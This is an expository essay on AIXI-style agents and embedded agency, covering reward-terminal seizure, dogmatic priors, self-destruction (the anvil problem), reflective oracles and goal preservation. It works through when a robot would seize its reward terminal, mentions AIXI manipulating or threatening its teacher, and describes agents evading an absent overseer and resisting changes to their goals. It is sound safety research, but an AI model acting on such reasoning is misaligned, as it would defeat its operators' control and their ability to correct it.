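Suppose a robot that runs AIXI sorts parcels, and an operator enters its reward at a terminal. Honest sorting earns 0.6 a step for ten steps, a total of 6. Alternatively, the robot can spend the first step trying to take over the terminal, which earns nothing in that step. If the attempt works, the robot enters a reward of 1 for itself in each of the nine remaining steps. If it fails, the operator gives it nothing more. With a probability $p$ of success, the attempt is worth $9p$, so the robot makes it if

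$$9p > 6, \qquad \text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

AIXI calculates $p$ by adding up the posterior weights of the environments in which the attempt works. If they total 0.8, the attempt is worth 7.2 and the robot goes for the terminal. If they total 0.2, the attempt is worth 1.8 and the robot keeps sorting.

For an honest reward of $r$ a step over $n$ steps, the threshold is $rn/(n-1)$. With a reward of 0.6, it falls to about 0.61 over a hundred steps, because losing the first step matters less. If a lenient operator lets the robot go back to receiving 0.6 a step after a failed attempt, the threshold over ten steps drops to one in six. An honest reward of 0.9 a step would remove the incentive over ten steps, but not over a hundred.

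Cole Wyeth, a researcher who works on AIXI, concludes in *Modeling versus Implementation* that an agent like this probably seizes control of its reward mechanism by default. In a 2012 discussion, Hutter instead says that AIXI would probably not hack its reward system, because that would lead to death and little reward in the long run. In the example, a robot that seizes the terminal but runs out of power five steps later gets a total reward of at most 5, so it would do better to sort parcels. But Hutter also expects AIXI to manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. He presents these as informal answers to questions that are mostly unexplored.

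The conclusion holds only if the robot's actions can affect the terminal or the person using it, enough time remains to benefit, and the gains outweigh any punishment or loss of power that follows. The agent must also want the reward itself. An agent whose utility depended on where the parcels ended up would gain nothing from a false number on a terminal, as long as its beliefs about the parcels stayed accurate.

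The robot must also think it likely enough that seizing the terminal would work, and ordinary experience may not teach it this. One program might compute reward from the parcels and another from what somebody types. As long as the operator types honestly, both programs output the same rewards and neither loses weight. The robot then favours the shorter program, unless it finds an experiment that distinguishes the two and sacrifices little reward.

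The robot can seize the terminal without modifying itself, because the terminal is outside the agent and the robot follows the same policy before and after. A theorist can therefore identify this danger without a theory of how agents rewrite themselves, although the model leaves out any damage the robot might do to its own processor while seizing the terminal.

### What researchers use AIXI for

Yudkowsky (2015) compares AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere of a physics course, an unrealistic object that students must be able to picture before they can understand anything more complicated. He also considers Hutter's proposal a watershed for alignment theory, because it was the first complete specification of an agent with unlimited computing power in a Cartesian setting and gave people a precise example of a non-aligned agent. AIXI illustrates why a sufficiently intelligent machine need not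 do what its makers meant. It may well work out their intentions, but its formula adds up only rewards, so those intentions matter to it only as far as they affect reward.

Wyeth uses AIXI to predict why plans for aligning AI will fail. He thinks AIXI is a roughly appropriate model of an agent much more intelligent than anything it has to deal with, because AIXI is uncertain about facts but never short of computing power. He is more cautious about using an abstract model to show that a plan will succeed, because the model would have to stay accurate through vast increases in intelligence. Finding a fault is easier, because one counterexample is enough. For example, a capable agent that takes over its reward button disproves the claim that the button will keep any agent under control, however capable.

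AIXI is also a starting point for more elaborate theories. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which sets out a mathematical research programme on AI alignment, begins with AIXI, which it describes as "a simplistic model of ideal agency".

### The choice of universal machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. This does little harm in pure prediction. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) states that Solomonoff's priors for different universal machines differ only by a constant factor. This is because one machine can run another's programs through a translator of fixed length. A poor choice of machine may cause extra wrong predictions at first, but each wrong prediction lowers the weight given to the programs that made it.

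For an agent that acts, a wrong belief can prevent the experiment that would correct it. Suppose program B in the button example instead gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent presses right, whatever it does next. Pressing right is then worth $0.2n$ and pressing left $0.5n$, so AIXI presses left. Because pressing left provides no evidence against B, AIXI never presses right, however large $n$ is, even if C is the true environment.

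Leike and Hutter turn this into a general result. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, such as "do nothing". Construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the universal mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but pays 0 forever once it deviates. Then form the new mixture

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. This still gives some weight to every environment, so it is a legitimate universal mixture for some choice of machine. While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts predict the same percepts and no observation can change their relative weights, which remain $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$. If rewards are scaled so that a policy's value lies between 0 and 1, deviating is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ for as long as it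 expects $\pi$ to be worth more than $\varepsilon$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an AIXI that expects 0.05 from doing nothing will keep doing nothing, even if it could get 0.9 by acting. Leike and Hutter call $\xi'$ a dogmatic prior because the fear of "hell" keeps the agent loyal to an arbitrary ideology. In one of their examples, AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits but does worse than random guessing, because it has a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets only every third bit right.

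These results undermine much of what theorists had claimed for AIXI. In 2003, Hutter described the theory as parameter-free and argued that AIXI was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". The Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence, supported this description. It averages a policy's expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, and AIXI has the highest possible score because it is defined to maximise that average. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when another machine supplies the weights, and that for some machines doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

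Leike and Hutter also examine the claim that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The claim is true, but it is true of every policy. If policy B beats policy A in some environment, there is another environment where the two policies at some point choose different actions, and which from then on gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that chose A's action and 0 forever to one that chose B's. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", dependent on the choice of machine.

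One reply is that the machines in these proofs are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine that would exclude them. Requiring a short translator to and from some reference machine would limit the bias, but someone would still have to choose the reference machine. Defenders of AIXI also say that the choice of machine encodes background knowledge, and that an agent which believes an experiment would be catastrophic is right to avoid it. AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly. Its unfounded expectations of harm concern actions it never takes, and a teacher could correct some of them by supplying a history in which someone took those actions safely.

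Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than seems best given its beliefs. Leike and Hutter describe one such agent, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum whichever machine it uses. To do this, it must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It may also end up in a trap where all its options are poor, and still count as optimal because it chooses the best of them.

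The argument about the parcel robot also depends on the prior. With a dogmatic prior for "sort parcels and leave the terminal alone", AIXI would keep sorting, since the value of following that policy is far above $\varepsilon$. So not every AIXI seizes its reward channel when it can. This gives designers little help, because to construct the prior they would need a computable policy that already sorts parcels well and safely, and they could simply run that policy.

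### Planning for reward and training on reward

AIXI chooses each action by calculating how much reward will follow. Wyeth notes that standard reinforcement learning uses reward differently. During training, an algorithm adjusts a policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. After training, the policy carries out the behaviour it has learned, and may continue to do so even without reward.

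Suppose a company trains an ordinary parcel robot, and the robot never touches the terminal during training. Training then never reinforces seizing the terminal, so the finished policy may have no tendency to try. AIXI, however, could work out from its model of the world that seizing the terminal would increase its reward, without ever having done it.

A trained robot could still seize the terminal. It might do so by chance during training and receive a high reward, which would make the behaviour more likely. Or training might produce a policy that plans how to get reward, and something like the two-thirds calculation could then apply to it. Whether training produces such a policy is an empirical question that cannot be settled from AIXI's formula.

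## When the agent's hardware is part of the world it acts on

Any machine that ran AIXI, or an approximation of it, would be a physical object that its own actions could damage. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that such a machine might destroy itself without knowing it was doing so. The article is a dialogue in which Bensinger presents Yudkowsky's arguments and some of his own, while Xia, an invented defender of AIXI, keeps proposing repairs.

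### The anvil problem

The argument runs as follows:

1. AIXI only considers programs that receive its actions from outside and send back percepts.
2. None of these programs contains AIXI itself, because they are computable and AIXI is not. The computable variant AIXI*tl* has the same trouble. It only considers programs that run for at most $t$ steps, but needs roughly $t \cdot 2^l$ steps to choose an action.
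3. AIXI's formula assumes that it will choose every later action by the same rule, with a complete memory of the past.
4. So no hypothesis it considers describes an event that stops or alters its own decision-making.
5. In reality, an anvil that crushed the machine would stop it.
6. AIXI therefore leaves out the most important consequence when it calculates the value of dropping an anvil on itself, and it may drop the anvil.

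AIXI's experience determines what it would expect instead. Bensinger suggests that a robot which has learned that grit on its camera lens blurs its view might expect to see better with the camera gone. Suppose the robot would receive a reward of 0.6 per step for ten steps with the dirty lens, a total of 6, but expects 0.7 per step after smashing the camera, a total of 7. It drops the anvil to get the higher total, but receives no reward.

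Giving AIXI more information about its hardware would not obviously help. Xia proposes a scanner that passes over the machine's transistors and reports their states as percepts. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's output very well but would still calculate as if all its later actions followed from its present memories. However good its data, AIXI's hypotheses do not include the possibility that those memories are stored in a physical object that something could change.

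Xia then suggests training the robot by having a person watch it and lower its reward whenever it begins to lift the anvil, so that it learns to avoid danger without having to understand death. Bensinger raises several objections. The robot learns only what its trainers consider dangerous, so it gets no warning about hazards they fail to recognise. It may also accept a small punishment for the chance of a large reward. For example, a punishment of 5 does not deter a robot that sees a 10 per cent chance of gaining 100 at the bottom of a cliff. The robot may also notice that it is punished only when someone's hand is near the button, and try the cliff when nobody is there. Avoiding cliffs altogether would not work for a robot whose job is to rescue climbers.

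The commenter Peterdjones thought this asked too much, because pain keeps most people, though not all, from doing suicidally stupid things, and an AI that destroys itself is only a waste of money. That seems right if the aim is a working product, since the maker can weigh the cost of training against the cost of lost robots. But theorists proposed AIXI as an ideal of rational learning, so it matters why it makes mistakes. Bensinger distinguishes errors due to too little data from errors due to a bad prior, and AIXI should make only the first kind.

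Bensinger also uses this distinction to answer the objection that any learner can make a fatal first mistake. Another commenter, Cyan, pointed out that his children would have been maimed or killed by now if their parents hadn't watched them. Bensinger agreed that the right kind of mind is not enough without experience, but for him the key question is whether AIXI ever develops a conception of death through experience. If it does, he wrote, his criticism is "very wrong".

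### Can AIXI expect its own end?

Step 4 of the argument is too strong. Some programs in AIXI's mixture print a number of percepts and then run forever without printing more. Wyeth, commenting under Bensinger's article, pointed out that AIXI does consider these programs, and that one of them may sometimes be its most plausible hypothesis. Bensinger is right that programs that halt represent the end of everything, not a world that continues without AIXI, but AIXI may act on them much as it would on programs that represent such a world.

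In AIXI's formula, a program that stops printing before the last step matches no complete sequence of percepts, so it contributes no reward. An early end therefore counts as a total of zero. (The formula drops even the rewards that came before the end.) Suppose the robot with the dirty lens gives weight $s$ to programs that fall silent as soon as the anvil lands. Dropping the anvil is then worth $7(1-s)$, and the robot leaves it alone if

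$$7(1-s) < 6, \qquad \text{that is, if } s > \tfrac{1}{7}.$$

This protection depends on where the designers set the zero point of the reward scale. If they subtract 1 from every reward, continuing to work is worth $-4$ and dropping the anvil is worth $-3(1-s)$, which is better for every value of $s$. The robot now drops the anvil, and it values doing so more highly the surer it is that the anvil will end everything. Subtracting a constant from every reward would not change the choices of an agent that expected to keep receiving rewards whatever it did.

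The size of $s$ also matters. Bensinger expects it to be tiny, because a program with a special rule for ending is longer than the same program without the rule. Xia objects that after the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, AIXI would readily predict 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on, although it has never seen a zero. But a robot's percepts before an anvil hits it won't look like a countdown.

Cyan thought instead that the program in which a crushed robot stops receiving percepts would be shorter. Perhaps the shortest program that fits the robot's percepts simulates the physics of the whole room, including the robot. A crushed robot in that simulation receives no more percepts, and a program in which it carried on would need an extra clause to exempt it from physics. The commenter itaibn0 replied that every program in AIXI's mixture has to single out the robot's machinery anyway, to specify where its actions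 enter and where its percepts come from.

A difference of a few bits can change what the robot does. If the exemption takes three extra bits, the program with an ending has eight times the weight of the other program, so $s = 8/9$ and the robot is safe. If the ending takes three extra bits, $s = 1/9$, which is below one seventh, and the robot drops the anvil. The program lengths depend on the universal machine, as with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, so "what AIXI would do" may have no single answer.

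Surviving does not teach the robot about anvils. Each percept rules out the programs that would have stopped producing percepts by then, and Wyeth notes that the probability the robot gives to its percepts ending eventually approaches zero. This is reasonable given the robot's experience so far, but that experience is little guide to the effect of an anvil it has never dropped. The robot might learn from watching others, though one commenter, cromulented, doubted this because the destruction of a twin is just one more percept for the survivor. Another commenter, matheist, answered by imagining a room of AIXI*tl* machines with mirrors and access to each other's percepts. One of them sees that an anvil turns another machine's percepts to garbage, reasons that the simplest program treats all the machines alike, and stays away from anvils. Whether a machine would generalise to its own case in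 this way again depends on which program is shorter.

AIXI might stay safe without knowing that it can die. The commenter dankane supposed that AIXI discovers a computer in the room whose outputs always match its own choices. AIXI could conclude that its choices would no longer affect its rewards if the computer broke, which would give it a reason to protect the computer. Bensinger agreed that AIXI could learn this but expected it to treat the computer as a tool, like a shovel, and so to experiment on it more freely than on something it took to be itself. AIXI might also think that its choices would still affect the world in some other way if the computer broke, as some people believe that the mind escapes when the brain dies.

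V_V, another commenter, asked how AIXI would come to give enough weight to worlds where its later actions have no effect, if some actions cannot be undone. On this view, irreversibility is much of the problem. Even an agent with a perfectly realistic picture of itself would be in trouble if it faced an unlabelled button that might kill it. V_V thought that humans cope through both innate expectations and teaching, and that something similar could in principle work for AIXI.

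The Cartesian boundary can cause errors even when nothing irreversible happens. Suppose a robot reads the code for a door and can then walk to the door past a magnet that erases the code from its memory. The robot can recover the code by going back and reading it again. But AIXI plans the route past the magnet as if it will still know the code when it arrives, because its formula bases every later choice on the complete history.

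The anvil problem identifies something that AIXI's formula cannot represent, but it does not prove that AIXI would destroy itself. Nobody has proved that AIXI would protect itself either, but the lack of a proof is not evidence that it would destroy itself. Wyeth reports that Hutter doesn't expect a problem in practice, because an agent can learn how its hardware works by watching its own body through its camera, as a person sees their hand holding a pen. He adds an exception for the part that produces and stores the agent's chosen actions, which worries Bensinger most.

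Bensinger proposes an agent with "bridge hypotheses", adjustable beliefs about which physical states correspond to its experiences. The agent would look for the simplest lawful universe in which its data are likely to arise somewhere, whereas AIXI looks for the simplest program that sends it the data. He concedes that he has not worked this out mathematically.

### Predicting actions along with percepts

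An obvious repair is for the agent to predict its actions along with its percepts, applying Solomonoff's method to the whole sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$ as if the same laws produced both. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. They found that theorists usually assumed this approach would fail, but that nobody had analysed it in detail.

They compare two ways of forming beliefs about the whole sequence. The *dualistic mixture* pairs every policy $\pi$ with every environment $\nu$:

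$$\xi_{\text{dual}} = \sum_{\nu,\pi} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, 2^{-K(\pi)}\, \nu^{\pi}.$$

Here $\nu^\pi$ gives the probabilities of histories when $\pi$ acts in $\nu$. Because the two weights are multiplied, a policy is equally likely in every environment, and the agent's actions provide evidence about the world only through the percepts they produce. Predicting percepts from this mixture recovers AIXI's ordinary beliefs, up to a constant factor.

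Joint AIXI also allows hypotheses $\nu_i$ that don't split into a policy and an environment. Its prediction for the next percept is

$$\xi^U(e_t \mid h_t a_t) = \sum_i \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h_t a_t)}{\xi_U(h_t a_t)}\;\nu_i(e_t \mid h_t a_t),$$

where $w_i$ is the prior weight of $\nu_i$, and $\xi_U$ is the mixture of all the $\nu_i$. A hypothesis gains weight if it predicted the agent's actions well, including the action it is now considering.

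Suppose a robot gives equal weight to two hypotheses. In the first, it presses the left button with probability 0.9, and the reward for left is 1. In the second, it presses left with probability 0.1, and the reward for left is 0. The reward for the right button is 0.7 in both. If the robot's beliefs about its policy and its environment are independent, its expected reward for pressing left is 0.5, so it presses right. Joint AIXI treats pressing left as evidence for the first hypothesis, so its expected reward for left is $0.9/(0.9+0.1) = 0.9$, and it presses left. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. The main alternative, causal decision theory, evaluates an action only by its effects.

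Wyeth and Hutter then ask whether joint AIXI's beliefs let it learn how its environment works. Since its actions come from a computation outside its hypotheses, they could find no useful guarantee about them, and they analyse the worst case, where an adversary picks the actions. Their test environment could hardly be simpler. The agent outputs a bit, and its reward is a copy of that bit. They prove three negative results:

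- There is an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit copies the one before it, but $\xi_U$ never becomes reliably confident of the copies. For some number below 1, the probability it gives to the correct copy falls below that number again and again, forever. (This adapts an earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane.)
- In the copying environment, some sequence of actions therefore makes the total probability that joint AIXI's beliefs give to the correct percepts shrink towards zero. If the probability of a correct copy is 0.9 on fifty occasions, for instance, those occasions alone reduce the total to about 0.005.
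- Joint AIXI's beliefs do not "dominate" AIXI's, meaning that they do not always give a sequence of percepts at least some fixed fraction of the probability AIXI gives it. AIXI's total for the correct copies never falls below a fixed positive number, because one of its hypotheses is the copying environment itself.

The usual proof that AIXI learns to predict its percepts relies on such a lower bound, so it can't be used for joint AIXI.

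All three results need an adversary, and the harmful sequence of actions must be uncomputable. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

Solomonoff's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1, because some programs never print another bit. Normalisation corrects this by dividing each probability by their total, so 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25. The normalised agent eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions the adversary picks, provided the interaction goes on forever. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but leave the question open. Normalisation is unhelpful for the anvil problem, because the missing 0.2 was the probability the agent assigned to receiving nothing more, and removing it makes the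 agent certain of another percept.

They also describe a set of beliefs that keeps joint AIXI's hypotheses but adjusts each hypothesis's weight only by how well it predicted percepts. With these beliefs, the robot with two buttons would value left at 0.5. These beliefs dominate both AIXI's and joint AIXI's, so the copying environment does not defeat them.

The informal criticism that AIXI is a dualist still holds, since it is true by definition. The claim that one cannot embed AIXI simply by predicting actions and percepts together holds only in part, as a theorem about worst-case predictions. The paper does not prove that either agent would drop an anvil on itself.

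Joint AIXI can represent more about itself than AIXI can. For example, one of its hypotheses might describe a robot that works normally until something hits it and then turns left forever. But when joint AIXI plans, it still assumes that it will take the best available action at every later step. It can therefore believe that its policy may be overwritten without accounting for this in its plans. The theorems do not cover real overwriting either, except in the sense that a sequence chosen by an adversary could contain anything.

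### Letting the hypotheses contain the agent

Much of this difficulty arises because AIXI is harder to compute than any hypothesis on its list. One cannot simply add AIXI to the list, for a reason that goes back to Alan Turing. If a program could always compute what any program will output, one could write a program that computes its own output and then outputs the opposite, which is a contradiction.

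*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) approaches this problem through game theory, which gives players a special status even though real players are "no more fundamentally special than rocks or clouds". If players and their surroundings are instead modelled as ordinary programs, a contrarian program can do the opposite of whatever is predicted of it, so no predictor is always right. The paper's solution is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle answers correctly unless the probability is exactly $p$, in which case it may answer at random.

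This is enough to deal with the contrarian. Suppose it queries whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let $x$ be the true probability that it outputs 1.

- If $x > \frac12$, the oracle says yes and the program always outputs 0, so $x = 0$, which is a contradiction.
- If $x < \frac12$, the oracle says no and the program always outputs 1, so $x = 1$, which is also a contradiction.
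- If $x = \frac12$, the oracle may toss a fair coin. The program then outputs 1 half the time, as required.

Researchers at MIRI used this oracle to build a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include programs that consult the oracle. The agent is then no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, and some of those worlds can contain agents like itself.

The same construction solves a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. Two players meet repeatedly, and each starts with beliefs about the other's strategy. They can learn to predict each other if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives some positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses. But each player uses the best response to its own beliefs, so the set of strategies they consider must also contain the best responses to beliefs about that set. Such a set is hard to construct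 because the best response to a mixture of strategies is often more complicated than any strategy in the mixture, which is also why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reviews the history of the problem. In a trivial solution, each player is certain from the start that the other will play its part in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only its own. The players then have nothing to learn. Several impossibility theorems followed Kalai and Lehrer's paper. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) was the first to use reflective oracles to find a large enough set, although Wyeth and colleagues say it did not quite state or prove a solution to the original problem.

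"A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" describes a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to all reasonable beliefs about the set. In a known game that repeats forever, players with such beliefs come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. If they don't know the game, they can still do so by Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts on it for a while.

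Wyeth and Hutter consider the reflective version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. Its actions belong to the class of things it can predict, so there is no longer a reason to treat them as if an adversary chose them. A program that makes random choices can also approximate at least one reflective oracle, giving better answers the longer it runs. Nobody has shown that the exact version of AIXI can be approximated in this way.

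Reflective oracles therefore remove step 2 of the anvil argument, because the agent can consider worlds that contain machines as powerful as itself, including exact copies. They do not remove step 3, because the agent still chooses by a fixed rule and consults an oracle that no event in the world can damage. Wyeth and Hutter add that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat its own improvement.

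### Agents that learn about their own behaviour

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed an agent that treats its own policy as something to learn. Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture of environments, $\xi$, and adds a mixture $\zeta$ of policies it might be following. It updates $\zeta$ by watching its own actions, just as it updates $\xi$ by watching its percepts. It then chooses

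$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_t a),$$

which is the best action now if it behaves afterwards as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI, by contrast, searches through all its later choices and assumes that each one will be the best.

This matters for the trading program that may hold its share overnight. AIXI values holding at 0.72 whatever the risk of a fault. Suppose a self-predicting program has learned that it fails to sell after 40 per cent of such nights. It values holding at $0.72 \times 0.6 = 0.432$, which is less than the 0.5 it gets for selling now, so it sells. It can make this choice without a model of faults, because it only has to predict how often it will fail to sell.

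Self-AIXI was designed for a different purpose, to replace exhaustive planning with learning. In experiments with simplified versions of both agents, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in the other two. There is also a proof that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI on average. The proof requires the set of policies to include the one Self-AIXI actually follows, which is another grain-of-truth condition. Wyeth and colleagues later used reflective oracles to construct a self-predicting agent that meets this condition.

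The proof also needs an assumption about actions the agent doesn't normally take. Suppose a robot plays a game in rounds of two steps. Pressing green at the first step earns a reward of 0.1 for the round. Pressing red earns nothing at first, but pressing red again at the second step earns 1. If the robot's self-model gives it only a 5 per cent chance of pressing red the second time, it expects a reward of 0.05 from pressing red first, so it chooses green. It would press red at the second step and learn something about itself, but it never gets there, so it has, in effect, a dogmatic prior about its own behaviour.

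Catt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, one unusual action must not leave it much further from the best possible performance than it is on its usual path (at most about 11 per cent further when $\gamma = 0.9$). They conjecture that this holds except in exotic cases. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, consider Catt and colleagues' assumptions unjustified and prove a different version of the result. Their Self-AIXI takes a random action with a small probability $\tau$. They assume only a grain of truth and show that the agent eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible performance, where the margin depends on $\tau$.

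Random exploration solves the problem with the red button, but is dangerous near an anvil. If one of two buttons drops the anvil and $\tau = 0.01$, the robot presses that button at random with a probability of 0.005 at each step. The probability that it does so at least once within a thousand steps is above 99 per cent. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares the agent only with what is still possible after its past actions. Catt and colleagues note that agents meeting the strictest standards of long-run optimality die with certainty, and give this as a reason for using a weaker standard.

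Kim and Lee also introduce an agent with no model of the environment. It predicts how much reward will follow each action and usually picks the action with the highest prediction. These rewards depend on its later behaviour, which depends on its later predictions, so it too needs a grain of truth. Kim and Lee connect this self-reference with embedded agency. The agent represents nothing about itself except the reward its behaviour brings.

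Self-predicting agents can therefore expect to act badly, but the theorems about them assume that they always follow their own rule. If a fault actually rewrote the trading program, the proof would no longer apply to the program.

### Beliefs about universes that include the agent

Self-AIXI learns about its policy and its environment separately, so in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) still regard it as "decoupled" from its environment. Each hypothesis their own agents consider describes a whole universe, including how the agent acts and learns. As in joint AIXI, the agent's own actions can be evidence about the rest of the world.

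Their main interest is in how such agents deal with each other. Suppose two copies of a program can each cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting pays 1 or 2 more whatever the other does, so it is the only Nash equilibrium. But suppose an agent believes that its copy will make the same choice as itself with probability $p$. Cooperating is then worth $3p$ and defecting $5(1-p) + p$, and it cooperates if

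$$3p > 5 - 4p, \qquad \text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{5}{7}.$$

An agent that thinks causally would reply that its choice has no effect on the copy, and would defect.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior favouring short programs can justify a high $p$, because a universe with two similar agents can be described using the same code twice, which makes its description shorter than that of a universe with two unrelated agents. They prove that under such a prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. With reflective oracles, they obtain a grain of truth for a set of hypotheses that includes all computable universes. The agents then settle into what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each does the best it can given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are connected with those of others.

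These agents can represent the most about themselves. If a program can simulate a universe where a blow to the head changes how a robot acts, that universe can be one of the agent's hypotheses. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge on what happens, which would include its own odd behaviour after the blow. However, the part of the robot that makes the predictions has to survive the blow intact. Similarly, the equilibrium result applies to agents that keep choosing by their own method, so it doesn't cover an agent whose method has been replaced.

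Describing the whole system from outside can avoid this. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026), inspired by embedded agency, defines a joint model that groups two pasts together if they give the same probabilities for all future actions and observations. The model generates both actions and observations, rather than taking actions as input. If a robot breaks and behaves differently from then on, its past falls into a different group. But the model only predicts what the robot will do, so it can't recommend an action.

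A more direct way to let events change the agent is to connect its outputs to its own code. In the discussion of *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, one objection to doing this with AIXI*tl* was that the result would no longer be AIXI*tl*. A participant answered that it would still be AIXI*tl* for the first time step, though it would wrongly assume that its output doesn't affect its code. He expected it to replace itself very quickly, almost certainly with something useless, because it starts without a good model of what rewriting itself would do.

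## What a perfectly rational agent does when it can rewrite itself

An agent that rewrites its own code without a good model of the consequences will probably ruin itself. A perfectly rational agent would know what each rewrite does. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all such agents would keep the goal they have, even if they could swap it for an easier one.

An agent deciding whether to change its goals can judge the change only by its present goals. A future version with different goals would work for something else, so the change usually looks bad. Take a robot that collects gold. Digging brings in gold worth 0.6 at every step, idling brings in none, and the discount factor is 0.9, so digging forever is worth $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$. If the robot digs now but becomes a stamp collector from the next step on, it collects no more gold, so that plan is worth only 0.6.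 It therefore refuses to change, no matter how easy stamps are to find or how satisfied the stamp collector would be.

Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them. He also expects systems to guard against corruption of whatever measures their utility, but he allows that some exceptional systems will want to modify their utility functions.

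### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned the argument into a theorem. He proposed utility functions that depend on the agent's learned model of the world, and showed in two examples that an agent with such a function would not feed itself false observations. This would be little use if the agent then rewrote its utility function to reward false observations, so he asked whether it would want to.

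In his model, a policy $\pi$ returns both an action $a'$ and the policy $\pi'$ that the agent will use next. The value of a policy is

$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha'), \qquad v(\pi, ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(\pi, hao).$$

The first equation adds the utility of the history so far to the discounted value of acting and handing over to $\pi'$. The second averages over the observations that might follow. The best agent, $\pi^*$, always picks the pair of action and next policy with the highest value. Hibbard assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that $\pi^*$ switches policy only for a strict improvement. He then proves that $\pi^*$ never switches:

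1. Suppose that after some history, switching to another policy $\pi'$ is strictly better than keeping $\pi^*$, even if the agent takes the same action in both cases.
2. The same action leads to the same observations with the same probabilities. So after at least one of these observations, $\pi'$ must do better than $\pi^*$.
3. But after that observation, $\pi^*$ picks the best of all pairs of action and next policy, including the pair that $\pi'$ would pick. So $\pi'$ cannot do better, which is a contradiction.

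The constant discount factor matters because an agent without one can disagree with its later self. Suppose an agent gives weight 1 to utility now, 0.5 to utility one step away and 0.4 to utility two steps away. It can choose between a utility of 0.7 at step 2 and a utility of 1 at step 3. At step 1 it prefers to wait for step 3, since 0.4 is more than 0.35. At step 2 it would take the 0.7, since waiting is then worth only 0.5. An agent that foresees this at step 1 has a good reason to rewrite itself into one that waits.

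Hibbard argues that the agent can still improve its beliefs despite the theorem, because his definition of the agent already includes learning by comparing prediction models with past observations. The agent has to learn this way because it cannot judge a better model by forecasting with its present one. If the gold robot believes that the north mine is empty, its forecasts give it no reason to adopt a model in which the mine is full.

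Hibbard's result also depends heavily on the requirement that a rewrite be a strict improvement. Hibbard thinks the requirement is reasonable, since an agent has no reason to put effort into changing itself for no gain, and the Gödel machine has the same rule. But Everitt and colleagues point out that with this rule, the result holds even for an agent that doesn't realise a rewrite will affect its later actions. Such an agent sees two options of equal value and stays as it is. They also note that Hibbard proved only that one optimal policy doesn't modify itself, and that other policies with equally high value might.

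### When the environment can read the agent's code

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) had dropped another of Hibbard's assumptions. Its agent resembles AIXI but can modify its own code, which the environment can read but not change. The environment can therefore reward the agent for its code as well as its actions.

The Simpleton Gambit is an offer used to test perfectly rational agents that can rewrite themselves. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that the agent can get a higher reward than it could in any other way, but only if it makes itself unable to do anything except some default action. Suppose someone offers the gold robot gold worth 1 at every later step if it turns itself into a machine that sits still. Accepting is worth $0.6 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.6$, so a robot that trusts the offer accepts, destroying its ability to pursue its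 goal because this is the best way to achieve it.

If the robot thinks that the offer is honest with probability $p$, and expects nothing from a dishonest one, it accepts if

$$0.6 + 9p > 6, \qquad \text{that is, if } p > 0.6.$$

A robot that wrongly trusts the offer ends up with 0.6 and cannot go back to digging.

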